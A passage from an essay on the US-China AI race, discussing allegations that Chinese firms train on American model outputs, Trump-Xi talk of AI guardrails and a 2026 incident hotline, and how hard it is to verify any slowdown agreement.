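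If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too, without meaning to. American officials accuse several Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that this was the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, the speed of the Chinese companies depends partly on American progress, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead by less than the calculation suggests.

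The United States has not exhausted the alternatives to racing either. In May 2026 Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed working together on AI guardrails, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a pro-Trump group. In September the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down appeals for closer cooperation.

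Trump may have judged that China would not keep an agreement, and one would still be hard to verify. But he was choosing a policy, as Soviet leaders did when they changed pace in the 1920s. A state that falls a few months behind in AI does not go bankrupt, but its leaders can't know in advance how large a gap would be dangerous, which was also true of Soviet armaments. A hotline lets each side report an accident, but not check how fast the other is training its next model.
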